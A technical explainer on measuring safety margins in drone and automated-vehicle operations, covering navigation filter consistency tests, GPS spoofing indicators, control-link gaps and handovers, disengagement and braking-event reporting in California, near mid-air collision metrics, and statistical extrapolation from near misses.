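Suppose the predicted position has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the satellite measurement has one of 1.5 metres. If their errors are independent, the variance of the gap between them is 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. For a gap of 5 metres, the squared gap divided by this variance is 25/6.25 = 4. When the errors are normally distributed and the filter's uncertainties are right, this ratio averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 one time in twenty, so a single value of 4 is not unusual. For several measurements at once, the filter uses the matrix form *ν*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*ν*, where *ν* lists the gaps and *S* holds their expected variances and covariances. Its average should equal the number of measurements.

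The test becomes more informative over many flights. If the average on one route rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the variance of the gaps is 50% larger than the filter predicts. The likely cause is a new source of error on that route, which the filter does not model. The filter's reported uncertainty there is then probably too small, as is any protection level calculated from it. Where an independent reference exists, analysts can test the filter more directly by applying the same scaling to the true error.

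The innovation test can miss navigation errors. Many filters discard a measurement whose innovation is very large, so the worst values disappear from the average unless the log also counts rejected measurements. The test also needs a measurement. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026), which uses normalised innovation squared as a monitor on a drone, analyses how errors build up between satellite corrections while the drone navigates by its motion sensors. If satellite reception fails for ten seconds, the satellite test gives no result while the error grows. The time since the last accepted correction is therefore also worth logging.

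The test can also miss a slow drift in the satellite-derived position. The filter accepts each small step and shifts its estimate in the same direction, so the next prediction is wrong by nearly as much as the next measurement and the gap between them stays small.

### Jamming and spoofing

An attacker can cause such a drift deliberately. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), spoofing has interfered with a mission by US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border. The survey lists several indicators to monitor, including the signal-to-noise ratio, the Doppler shift (the change in a signal's frequency caused by relative motion), and disagreement between satellite navigation and cameras or motion sensors. These checks are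 light enough for small drones but work less well against stealthy spoofing.

Stronger defences are harder to obtain. Satellite operators could embed a hidden mark in their signals for receivers to verify, but according to the survey, this has not yet been deployed and depends on a global standard. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025) warns that the off-the-shelf sensors on drones are relatively easy to spoof and recommends a watermarking strategy as a baseline for estimating position under attack. In control engineering, watermarking usually means adding small secret variations to the aircraft's own commands. These variations cause slight movements that show up in genuine sensor readings but not in a counterfeit signal prepared in advance.

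The company can compare ordinary receiver logs across drones to help distinguish antenna faults from interference. If one drone has weak signals on every route, its antenna is the likely cause. If every drone has weak signals on the same street on the same afternoon, interference is more likely, and only this pattern is relevant to the safety of the route.

### A route with shrinking margins

Suppose the company flies one of its ten routes 500 times a month, and its safety case limits total error to 10 metres. For each flight, an analyst compares the logged track with surveyed landmarks in the drone's photographs and records the largest total error. In April these errors average 2.0 metres, and five flights exceed 4 metres. Over the summer, a glass-fronted building is built beside the route. In September, the errors on 475 flights are much the same as before, but on the other 25 the satellite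 signals reflect off the glass and the errors average 6 metres. The largest is 8.5 metres, so no flight exceeds the limit.

| Measure | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the largest errors | 2.0 m | 2.2 m |
| Flights beyond the 10 m limit | 0 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 4 m | 7 m |
| Flights beyond 4 m | 5 | 30 |

The mean rises by 20 centimetres, which a manager could easily attribute to the weather. The mean reflects a typical flight well, and the typical flight has not changed. The breach count correctly shows that the company has stayed within its limit, but it would be the same whether the largest error was 3 metres or 9.9 metres.

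The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of flights stay within. Its rise from 4 to 7 metres means that the margin at that level has halved, from 6 metres to 3. With 500 flights, the percentile depends on the worst five or six, so it is less steady than the mean and chance alone could move it noticeably from month to month. However, the number of flights beyond 4 metres rose from 5 to 30, which is far too large an increase to be chance. Smaller changes need the trend tests described later. The percentile also doesn't show how large the errors were in the worst 1% of flights, so the company should record the largest error too.

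These results depend on how the analyst groups the data. Across all ten routes, the mean of the largest errors would rise by only 2 centimetres, and the 99th percentile would still be below 5 metres if the other routes resembled this one in April. Pooling every second of every flight, instead of taking one value per flight, would also hide the change. If each flight lasts ten minutes and the reflections last ten seconds, the affected seconds on the 25 bad flights make up less than 0.1% of the total, too few to affect the 99th percentile.

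Splitting the total error into position-estimate error and path-following error helps the company choose a remedy, because the total alone does not show which has grown. If position-estimate error has grown near the building, the company can move the route or add a sensor that does not rely on satellites. If path-following error has grown instead, the likely cause is wind around the building, and the company might lower the wind limit or tune the autopilot better.

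### Delay, availability, continuity and integrity of the link

Link quality also has several parts that a single score would hide. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *OSO 6* guidance lists four main parameters and refers to ICAO for their definitions. These parameters describe a transaction, such as an operator's command to hold position followed by the drone's confirmation.

- **Transaction expiry time** is the longest the operator should wait for the transaction to finish before trying something else. It sets the limit on delay.
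- **Availability** is the probability that the link is working when someone needs to start a transaction.
- **Continuity** is the probability that a transaction, once started on a working link, finishes before it expires.
- **Integrity** is the probability that a transaction finishes without an undetected error. The word has a different meaning here from the one in navigation.

The standards leave many of the values for the operator to choose. The UK CAA expects operators to define the integrity and availability that each use of the link needs. The US standard for control links, DO-377B, dates from December 2023. According to GlobalSpec, it does not apply to flights under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones.

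Mobile-network standards usefully count a message that arrives too late as a failure. iTecSpec's *Performance requirements*, a copy of part of the standard for drones on mobile networks, defines reliability as the probability of successful transmission within the required delay. For video used to control a drone beyond the pilot's sight, it requires 99.99% reliability within 140 milliseconds.

A link's measured reliability can depend heavily on whether late replies count as failures. In *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) flew drones over a semi-rural part of the United States with a modem on a commercial 4G network. The network delivered 5,130 of 5,159 test packets, or 99.44%, but about a fifth of the round trips took longer than 150 milliseconds. For an operator who needed a reply within that time, the link would have worked about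 80% of the time.

### Gaps that averages hide

Lost-link counts leave out gaps shorter than a set time. The SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), a regulation from Sierra Leone's aviation authority, calls these shorter gaps interruptions. It defines an interruption as any period when the link is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or not trustworthy enough, but not for long enough to count as lost. Interruptions are natural precursors of lost links and are much more common.

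Overall availability does not distinguish several short gaps in a link from one long gap. Suppose one ten-minute flight has six gaps of two seconds and another has a single gap of twelve seconds. Both have an availability of 98%. If the company declares a link lost after five seconds, only the second flight has a lost link. The number of gaps and the longest gap on each flight distinguish the two cases.

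Average signal strength is an even worse guide. In one hour-long flight, Chintareddy and colleagues recorded 217 handovers, in which the network moves the connection from one cell to another. Near the ground, the drone changed cells about 2.2 times a minute. At roughly 90 to 140 metres up, it received the strongest signals of the flight but changed cells 7.1 times a minute, and one handover added 275 milliseconds to the round trip. At that height the modem had a clear line to many masts, so small fluctuations sent the connection back and forth between cells of similar strength. Signals from the masts also interfered with one another. Slightly more than half of the handovers reduced the delay, so the average change in delay would have hidden the harmful ones.

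The detailed results come from one flight on one network, but the simulations in *Altitude-Dependent RSRP and RSRQ Trade-offs in 5G NR UAV Networks* (2026) also show interference growing with height. Signal strength fell with height in those simulations, whereas it rose during the flight. Both sources indicate that signal strength alone is not enough to judge a link in the air.

Newer networks also have gaps. In *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?*, Melo, Kadota and colleagues (2026) analysed 547 recordings from four commercial 5G operators. They looked for handovers that the network had recorded as successful but that preceded at least a second without data. The company would not find these gaps in a list of failed handovers. At 300 metres, 16.9% of handovers were of this kind, and the median gap lasted about 2.2 seconds. At 80 metres, closer to where delivery drones fly, they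 used a figure of 8.1%, with gaps of about the same length.

Counting handovers instead of gaps would also mislead. Melo and colleagues simulated a drone corridor in São Paulo and made the network slower to change cells, which at first reduced both the handovers and a calculated risk score. When they slowed the changes further, handovers kept falling but the risk score rose, because drones stayed on fading connections too long.

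### Mapping gaps by place, height and time

Melo and colleagues treat a drone's possible location as a circle whose radius grows at the drone's top speed until the next report arrives. At 14 metres per second, a 2.2-second gap between reports adds about 31 metres to the radius. Even if the drone's own navigation is working perfectly, the operator and the traffic-management service know less about where it is. This added uncertainty hardly matters over a field, but it might near a crowd or another aircraft.

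The frequency of gaps also varies along a route. On one route between city and countryside, Melo and colleagues found that the share of handovers followed by a gap ranged from 14% in the rural part to 22% near the edge of the city, a difference that would have been hidden in an average for the whole route.

The company should therefore record the position, height and time of each gap, along with the flying time in each part of the map, so it can calculate rates. Chintareddy and colleagues grouped their measurements into 10-metre height bands. They also trained models to predict signal measures where they had not flown, and the predictions were less accurate when the training data lacked a height than when it lacked random measurements. If the company changes its cruising height from 60 to 80 metres, it should measure the link again.

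Link measurements depend on when they are taken, because networks change and their load varies. GSMA's *Aerial Connectivity Joint Activity* (2022), from the mobile operators' trade association, advises that measurement campaigns define the flight heights and take account of the terrain, the route, the time of day and the number of drones flying at once. Link quality can also change a lot over months. Chintareddy and colleagues also tested a Starlink satellite terminal, and its typical round-trip time fell from 40–60 milliseconds in September 2025 to 20–30 milliseconds in December. The company would want to notice a similar increase quickly.

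A second link reduces gaps in the overall connection but makes gaps in each link harder to see, so the company needs to log each link separately for monitoring. The FAA's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* describes flights that switched automatically between three types of link. No single link covered all the terrain, but the combination achieved high availability. The report also suggests including delay among the measurements used to decide when to switch.

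Links that each work can still give poor service when combined. If data travels over a fast path and a slow one, packets from the fast path may have to wait for the others before the receiver can put them in order. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), a study of drones using mobile, mesh and satellite links, therefore recorded packet arrival times and the amount of data waiting at the receiver, as well as the delay on each path. These records can reveal that a video feed froze while every link was up.

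### When the measurements fail

An indicator can also change, or fail to change, because of how the company collects its data, and clocks are a common source of error. If a drone's clock runs 50 milliseconds ahead of the server's, messages from the drone appear 50 milliseconds faster than they were, and messages to it appear 50 milliseconds slower. Round-trip time avoids this error because one clock measures both ends, but it cannot show which direction was slow. Clock differences also affect navigation data. For a drone flying at 15 metres per second, a 0.2-second difference between its log and the reference looks like a position error of 3 metres along the path.

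A software update may change how often the drone records data. If the drone goes from checking the link five times a second to once a second, it will catch only about 40% of 0.4-second gaps instead of all of them, so the gap count drops although the link is the same. Slower recording also tends to lower the largest recorded position error, because the drone is less likely to take a reading when the error peaks. The company can keep the old and new data comparable by thinning the older data to match the new rate.

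Inconsistent names and formats cause similar problems in a mixed fleet. The ASSURE researchers found that manufacturers label the same quantity differently and that the documents explaining the labels may be missing or out of date. They mapped each manufacturer's labels by hand when defining an event. They also compared aircraft positions only at the recorded moments, without estimating positions in between, so they could miss the closest approach between two aircraft if it fell between readings.

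Agreement between sensors is weak evidence of accuracy when they share a fault. Suppose a drone has two satellite receivers, each with an error of 3 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging the two positions reduces the error to about 2.1 metres. If both receivers pick up the same reflection, the average is still 3 metres out, but the software may report an error of 2.1 metres and the receivers will agree almost perfectly. Yan and colleagues note that reported uncertainty can be too small because this kind of dependence is overlooked. A reference position calculated later from the same antenna's signals may also share the error, so the delivery company used landmarks in photographs.

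Missing records are most harmful when they come from the worst flights. A crash can destroy the memory card, and a sudden loss of power can leave a file unreadable. If the drone sends its log over the control link, the log will have gaps where the link failed. Storing the data on board and uploading it after landing prevents these gaps, but doesn't protect the data from a crash or power loss.

In the glass building example, if the company lost the logs of the 25 bad flights, the 99th percentile would return to 4 metres and the mean to 2.0. The company can detect the loss by comparing the number of logs with a separate count of take-offs. It can then calculate the percentile twice, first assuming that the missing flights were ordinary and then that they all exceeded the limit. Once more than 1% of the logs are missing, the second calculation puts the 99th percentile beyond 10 metres, and the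 company can no longer claim from its data that the margin is intact.

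## Counting disengagements, contingency manoeuvres and near misses

Position error and link delay can be measured throughout a flight, but many other indicators count events. A disengagement is a switch from automated control to a human or to a fallback function. A contingency manoeuvre, such as holding, returning or landing, is a pre-planned automatic response to a fault. Both counts depend on what staff agree to call an event and on how many opportunities there were for one.

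### Defining an event and its exposure

When a drone stops receiving commands and holds its position, the company's record should include the trigger (five seconds without a command), the conditions (place, height, wind and software version), the barrier that acted (the automatic hold) and the remaining margin (enough battery for another nine minutes). If the record left out the margin, this hold would look the same as one that ended with the battery almost empty.

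The trigger for counting a disengagement should be something software can find in the log without relying on anyone's opinion. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of remotely driven cars, counts a disengagement when the safety driver in the car presses a pedal or moves the steering wheel, so two analysts with the same log would get the same count. These actions do not show whether the driver needed to step in, so that judgement belongs in a separate field, which staff can revise without changing the count.

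The company also has to decide when to count several events as one. A link that drops five times in twenty seconds probably has a single cause. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and left Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. Counting each stopped car measures the disruption, but the power cut counts as one event in an estimate of how often such disruptions happen.

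The company should then divide each count by the right measure of exposure. A link can drop at any moment in flight, so lost links per flight hour allows a fair comparison between routes of different lengths. A detect-and-avoid system can fail only when another aircraft is nearby, so its failures should be counted per encounter.

Suppose the company counts any pass within 50 metres of another aircraft as an avoidance failure, and then moves some routes away from an airfield. With 60,000 flights a year both before and after the change, encounters fall from 2,000 to 500 a year and failures fall from 40 to 20. Failures per flight have halved, but failures per encounter have doubled from 2% to 4%. People in the air face less risk, but the avoidance function is doing worse in the encounters that remain. The company needs both rates to see this. It also needs a fixed definition of an encounter,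 because widening the radius from one kilometre to two would add easy encounters and make the function look better.

Event counts should also be compared with exposure in each set of conditions. If 30 of 40 automatic holds happened in strong wind, but so did three-quarters of the flying, the hold rate was no higher in strong wind than in other conditions, and the count doesn't suggest that wind was the cause. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends splitting the data by the variables that affect risk before comparing rates. A company can do this only if it also logs the conditions on uneventful flights.

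### Why a disengagement rate misleads

Until April 2026, California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. The rule covered cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the state never defined "immediate" or "safe operation". According to The Robot Report, each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement.

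The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a campaign group's press release, gives these figures:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog called it frightening that Uber planned to deploy Nuro's technology on such results. Nuro's figure had fallen from 2,044 miles the year before, a drop too large to be chance that deserves an explanation. But Zoox looks three times as good as Waymo in the same table, and few people would conclude from 20 events, counted under Zoox's own reading of the rule, that its cars were three times as safe.

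*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020, so by this measure its cars had become about a third worse by 2025. Over the same years, Waymo built up a driverless passenger service. The disengagement reports left out that service because they covered only testing permits, in a period when Waymo drove tens of millions of miles in California. Test drivers may have been left with new areas and new software, where interventions are more likely.

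Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that compliance data can be accurate and still unfit for ranking companies. A disengagement is not the same as unsafe driving, and companies differ in where they drive and what they record. California's reports also omitted tests on private roads and in other states.

A falling rate within one company is also hard to interpret. The table below shows three ways operator takeovers at the delivery company could halve. All figures are per 1,000 flights. For simplicity, operators take over only when a drone is mishandling a difficult situation.

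| | Difficult situations | Share the drone mishandles | Share of those the operator catches | Takeovers | Mishandled and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 40% | 75% | 12 | 4 |
| The system improves | 40 | 20% | 75% | 6 | 2 |
| Operators intervene less | 40 | 40% | 37.5% | 6 | 10 |
| Routes become easier | 20 | 40% | 75% | 6 | 2 |

If operators have stopped intervening, uncaught situations have more than doubled even though the indicator has improved. If the routes are easier, the lower risk will last only until the company goes back to harder ones.

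Real takeovers also include many that were unnecessary. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a finding that test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. It reports that automatic disengagements became rarer with experience while manual ones stayed frequent. A total dominated by manual takeovers partly measures how much drivers trust the car. Rewarding a low total would be a mistake, because the easiest way to lower it is to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over.

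### California's present reporting rules

California abolished its disengagement reports under new regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. The *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons. It says the old rule covered any deactivation of automated driving, including precautionary ones, which is a broader description than the legal definition. Since the regulator itself described the rule so loosely, companies had probably interpreted it in several ways.

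California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out the three kinds of event that replaced disengagements:

- **System failure:** a malfunction stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and the human driver takes over in response.
- **Immobilisation:** a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
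- **Braking event:** a car in automated mode slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

What a company reports depends on its permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. Every permit also requires collision reports.

| Permit | Events | Exposure | Frequency |
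|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | System failures, braking events | Miles driven | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilisations, braking events | Miles driven | Monthly |
| Deployment | Immobilisations or system failures, depending on the type of vehicle | Miles driven | Quarterly |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. There is little to compare yet, and nothing links the old series to the new one.

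The new events are more closely related to safety, and a computer can detect a braking event without human judgement. But to compare companies on braking, an analyst would need the miles each drove on roads of 35 mph or more, because dividing by total mileage would make a company that tests mainly on slow streets look better than it should.

The new definition of a system failure leaves a more serious gap. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which examined more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 along with videos of road tests, describes cars that misperceived their surroundings although nothing had broken. For example, a test driver might brake because the car has not recognised a cyclist, although every component is working as designed. This might count as a failure because the definition includes "degraded" performance, but a company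 could argue that there was no malfunction. Under the old rule, the company would have had to report the intervention if safety required it. A drone company should record both faults and takeovers with no known fault.

### Replaying an event without the intervention

The best way to judge whether a takeover was necessary is to estimate what would have happened without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona, in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They gave the driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over, and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user.

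An overlap did not automatically count as a collision, because the other road user might have reacted differently to the simulated car. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The test driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the recorded car behind carries on, the two overlap. Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash. If the two still touched, the researchers estimated the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

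Over 6.1 million miles with test drivers and 65,000 without, there were 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so almost all takeovers had prevented awkward driving at most.

The rate also depends heavily on how a disengagement is defined. Schwall and colleagues counted every exit from automated mode. If the 29 contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Under California's narrower definition, Waymo reported one every 29,945 miles in 2020. The places and dates also differ, but those differences can hardly explain a rate more than 140 times higher.

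Replay is least reliable when the outcome depends on someone else's reaction. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 18 metres apart. If the front car brakes and the rear driver later brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 15 metres for each second the rear driver takes to respond. If the response takes 1.0 second, the cars stop 3 metres apart, but if it takes 1.4 seconds, they collide. Schwall and colleagues used a single response for each situation, for simplicity, and noted that a range of responses would give a probability of contact. A probability would be better for a claim about rates. If a fifth of drivers need more than 1.2 seconds, this event should count as 0.2 of a collision rather than zero.

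*DRARL* (2025), a paper on training driving software from disengagements, describes another problem that arises when the surrounding traffic can react. Recorded traffic cannot respond to the simulated car, but reactive traffic may never make the move that caused the disengagement. For example, if the driver took over because a van cut in, the simulated van may stay in its lane. *DRARL* uses the reason for the disengagement to keep the simulated traffic relevant.

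Replay also has to use the software version that was driving at the time of the event. Schwall and colleagues did this because engineers had since used the same events to improve the software, so results from a newer version would be biased in its favour. Because replay starts from a takeover, it cannot find dangerous situations in which nobody intervened.

### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

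For aircraft, the standard near miss is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Collisions are too rare to be a useful indicator. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the collision rate for large jets at about one per 650 million flight hours.

The definition ignores the size of the aircraft. Seen from the front, the zone is a rectangle 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high. Two airliners, each 118 feet across and 41 feet high, would touch in roughly a tenth of that area. For a light aircraft 36 feet across and 9 feet high and a drone 3 feet across and 1 foot high, the share is about 1 in 500. For two such drones, it is about 1 in 17,000. The calculation treats the aircraft as boxes and every path through the zone as equally likely, but it shows that ten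 near mid-air collisions between drones are not as dangerous as ten between airliners.

Many drones also normally fly closer to each other than the horizontal limit of 500 feet (about 150 metres), so two drones in neighbouring corridors could record a near mid-air collision every time they passed. The company could keep the standard zone for encounters with crewed aircraft and define a smaller one for encounters between drones.

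Distances should come from measurements, because people judge them badly. ASSURE's *Integrating Expanded and Non-Segregated UAS Operations into the NAS* (2022) compared 47 reported drone sightings near Dallas-Fort Worth airport with data from a drone detection system. The system detected a drone in the general vicinity of the reporting aircraft in only four cases, and all four drones were safely separated from the aircraft. The sensors may have missed some drones, but a count of sightings would still be a poor measure of near misses.

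Engineers judge an avoidance system by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

They calculate both probabilities over the same encounters. These come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when close together, which researchers in the United States built from nine months of radar tracks. If 100,000 simulated encounters produce 2,000 near mid-air collisions without the system and 250 with it, the risk ratio is 0.125. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS, the system on airliners, cuts collision risk about 8-fold (a ratio of about 0.125) when only one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold when both carry it and both crews follow its instructions.

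Some of the 250 may be encounters that would have ended safely if the system had not steered one aircraft towards the other. The ratio does not distinguish these cases from the rest, so engineers should count them separately. It also leaves out nuisance alerts, so a system that swerved away from every distant aircraft could have an excellent ratio.

The ratio applies only to the kinds of encounter in the model. Suppose half the aircraft near the company's routes are gliders that its drones cannot detect. The system has no effect on those encounters, so if the ratio is 0.125 for the others, it is 0.56 overall. The company can estimate the ratio in service by replaying its recorded encounters without the avoidance manoeuvre, although the other pilot's reaction is as uncertain as the rear driver's was on the road.

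Time to collision is a similar measure used in road safety. It is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 2 seconds left. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classes a simulated encounter as a near-crash if a generalised version of this time falls to half a second or less without contact. California's new braking reports include the distance to the object and the closing speed, so an analyst can calculate the time to collision from them.

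### Whether near misses predict accidents

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers still quote this ratio. People draw it as a triangle, with the harmless accidents at the base, and often conclude that reducing the number of harmless accidents will reduce the number of major injuries in proportion.

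Critics object that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his ratio, and that later studies found different ratios. More importantly, they object that different accidents have different causes. In 2005 an overfilled tower at BP's Texas City refinery led to an explosion that killed 15 people. Reducing slips and falls improves a refinery's injury rate but doesn't prevent this kind of accident. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe.

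Waymo's actual and simulated contacts in Phoenix suggest that the ratio of serious to minor collisions depends on the type of collision, although the numbers are small. Airbags deployed, or would have deployed, in 2 of the 16 rear-end collisions, 5 of the 15 angled ones and none of the 10 sideswipes. If a single triangle applied to every type, these shares would be about the same.

The actual and simulated contacts also differed in type. Fourteen of the 18 actual contacts were rear-end collisions, all with another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind. Only 2 of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, while 14 were angled. A company that worked only on its frequent minor bumps would have concentrated on being hit from behind and neglected the crashes its test drivers were preventing.

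A near miss helps predict an accident only if the two share a causal path, meaning that the same sequence would have ended in harm if one more barrier had failed or the timing had been slightly different. A drone detecting a helicopter late and passing 40 metres away meets this condition for mid-air collisions, while a hard landing in a gust does not, though it may help predict other accidents. For automated road vehicles, Perren and colleagues state that nobody has yet established how leading indicators correlate with risk, and that nobody can before deployment. A single drone company will have too few accidents to establish this correlation, so it has to argue for the causal path and check it whenever an accident happens.

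### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

Where the path is shared, the distances in near misses can give a rough estimate of the collision rate. Traffic researchers have used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions, to estimate crashes at junctions from near misses. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which values pass a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution.

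Return to the company's year with 40 passes within 50 metres. For each one, the analyst calculates the shortfall, which is 50 metres minus the closest distance between the two aircraft. A collision is a shortfall of 50 metres. The probability that a shortfall exceeds *y* is

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), and *σ* is the average shortfall. If the average is 8 metres, the probability that a close pass becomes a collision is e^(−50/8), or about 1 in 520. With 40 close passes a year, the company should expect a collision about once every 13 years.

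That answer depends heavily on *ξ*. The table keeps the average shortfall at 8 metres and changes only the shape:

| *ξ* | Chance that a close pass is a collision | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 4,400 | 111 years |
| 0 | 1 in 520 | 13 years |
| 0.1 | 1 in 195 | 5 years |

With 40 observations, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.16, which is too large to distinguish these three cases. If *ξ* were −0.2, the largest possible shortfall under the formula would be 48 metres, which implies that collisions never happen. An analyst who reported "once every 13 years" without the range would overstate the precision of the estimate.

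The method also assumes that close passes are independent and that the traffic and software stay the same throughout the year. A threshold of 100 metres would provide more data, but many of the passes would be ordinary traffic that has little to do with collisions. A threshold of 20 metres would leave almost no data. Position errors matter too, since an error of 5 metres is a large part of an average shortfall of 8 metres.

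The most doubtful assumption is that the same process produces both passes at 40 metres and collisions. If the drone makes an emergency dive when another aircraft comes within 15 metres, collisions may be rarer than the curve suggests. If the sensor occasionally fails completely, the drone will not avoid the other aircraft, and collisions may be more common. If no such failure happened during the year, the 40 distances would not show that one was possible.

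The company can at least check the curve against closer passes as they occur. All three versions in the table predict about one pass a year within 20 metres. If the company records five in a year, its traffic or avoidance function has probably changed, or the curve was wrong from the start. In either case, it should stop relying on the estimate.

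## Finding weak signals in flights that ended well

Counts of disengagements and near misses include only flights with an event that met the definition of one or the other. Most flights have no such event, but some of them contain a weak signal, a small or ambiguous change in the data that may point to higher risk but breaches no limit by itself. To find these signals, a company has to examine the records of flights that seemed normal.

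### Airline flight-data monitoring and its transfer to drones

Airlines have long used flight-data monitoring to find weak signals in flights that ended well. Staff download the recordings of ordinary flights, and software searches them for exceedances, which are moments when a quantity passes a set value, such as when an aircraft descends too fast close to the ground. The aircraft may have landed normally, and the crew may have thought no more about it.

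American airlines also pool their data. ASSURE describes an FAA programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, that connects about 185 sources, including flight recordings, crew reports and weather records. It holds safety data from 99% of US air carrier operations, which the carriers supply voluntarily. Pooling can make a weak signal easier to detect. If ten airlines each have one odd approach a month to the same runway, each may put it down to chance, but an analyst who sees all ten has reason to investigate.

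ASSURE found that drone operators were underrepresented in the programme, as were operators of charter and small cargo flights under the FAA's Part 135 rules, which also cover Amazon's drone deliveries. ASSURE's prototype gave drone operators some of the same tools. They could upload their logs, see what percentage of flights contained each type of event, compare their fleet with others, and replay a close pass from above or from the side. The events included a low battery, a battery that was not charging, and flight above the altitude limit.

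Exceedances work as well for drones as for airliners, but a drone could climb past a cable with centimetres to spare without triggering any of these events. The delivery company therefore also needs open-ended screening, which can start by searching for flights that differ from others like them.

### Reviewing a month of completed flights

An analyst can begin by grouping flights that should have similar results because they had the same route and software version and similar wind and loads. Suppose the company's drones must land with at least 20% of their battery left, and usually land with about 30% after the longest route and 60% after the shortest. A drone that lands with 45% after the shortest route wouldn't stand out in a list of all flights, but if the standard deviation for comparable flights is 3 percentage points, it is five standard deviations below their average. It may have a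 worn motor, and the analyst can send it for inspection long before it comes near the 20% limit.

Comparing a flight only with recent ones can hide drift. If all the batteries age together, every flight will look normal compared with recent flights while the reserve falls month after month. The analyst should also compare each flight with a fixed baseline, such as the first three months of service.

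The analyst then looks for shrinking margins and repeated recoveries. A recovery is any return to normal after something has gone wrong, such as completing a descent on the second attempt after abandoning the first. One recovery shows that a barrier worked, but several at the same address suggest that the operation has come to depend on it. Suppose the company's drones abandon 1 descent in 200 overall, but 6 of the 20 at one house. At the usual rate, the analyst would expect 0.1 abandoned descents in 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A new obstacle, such as a washing line, may be in the way, but the delivery list would show no problem because all 20 parcels arrived.

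Some weak signals appear only when an analyst combines data from several sensors. Jumps in motor current and sideways lurches are both common in gusty weather, but if they happen at the same moment in still air, the drone may have touched something, like the one that snagged a kite line. Many drones estimate height both from lidar, which times laser pulses reflected from the ground, and from air pressure or satellite signals. Each record may look smooth by itself even though the difference between them grows whenever it rains. These comparisons depend on synchronised clocks, for the reasons given earlier for navigation data.

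Such filters will flag some flights by chance. If the company checks 20 measures on each flight, and each cut-off flags one normal flight in 1,000, its 5,000 monthly flights will produce about 100 flags even when nothing is wrong. The analyst can start with the flagged flights on which several related measures moved together.

The filters also miss problems that leave every chosen measure looking normal. To find those, the analyst should draw a random sample of unflagged flights and review each one in full, including any video. Ideally, the reviewer doesn't know which flights the filters flagged.

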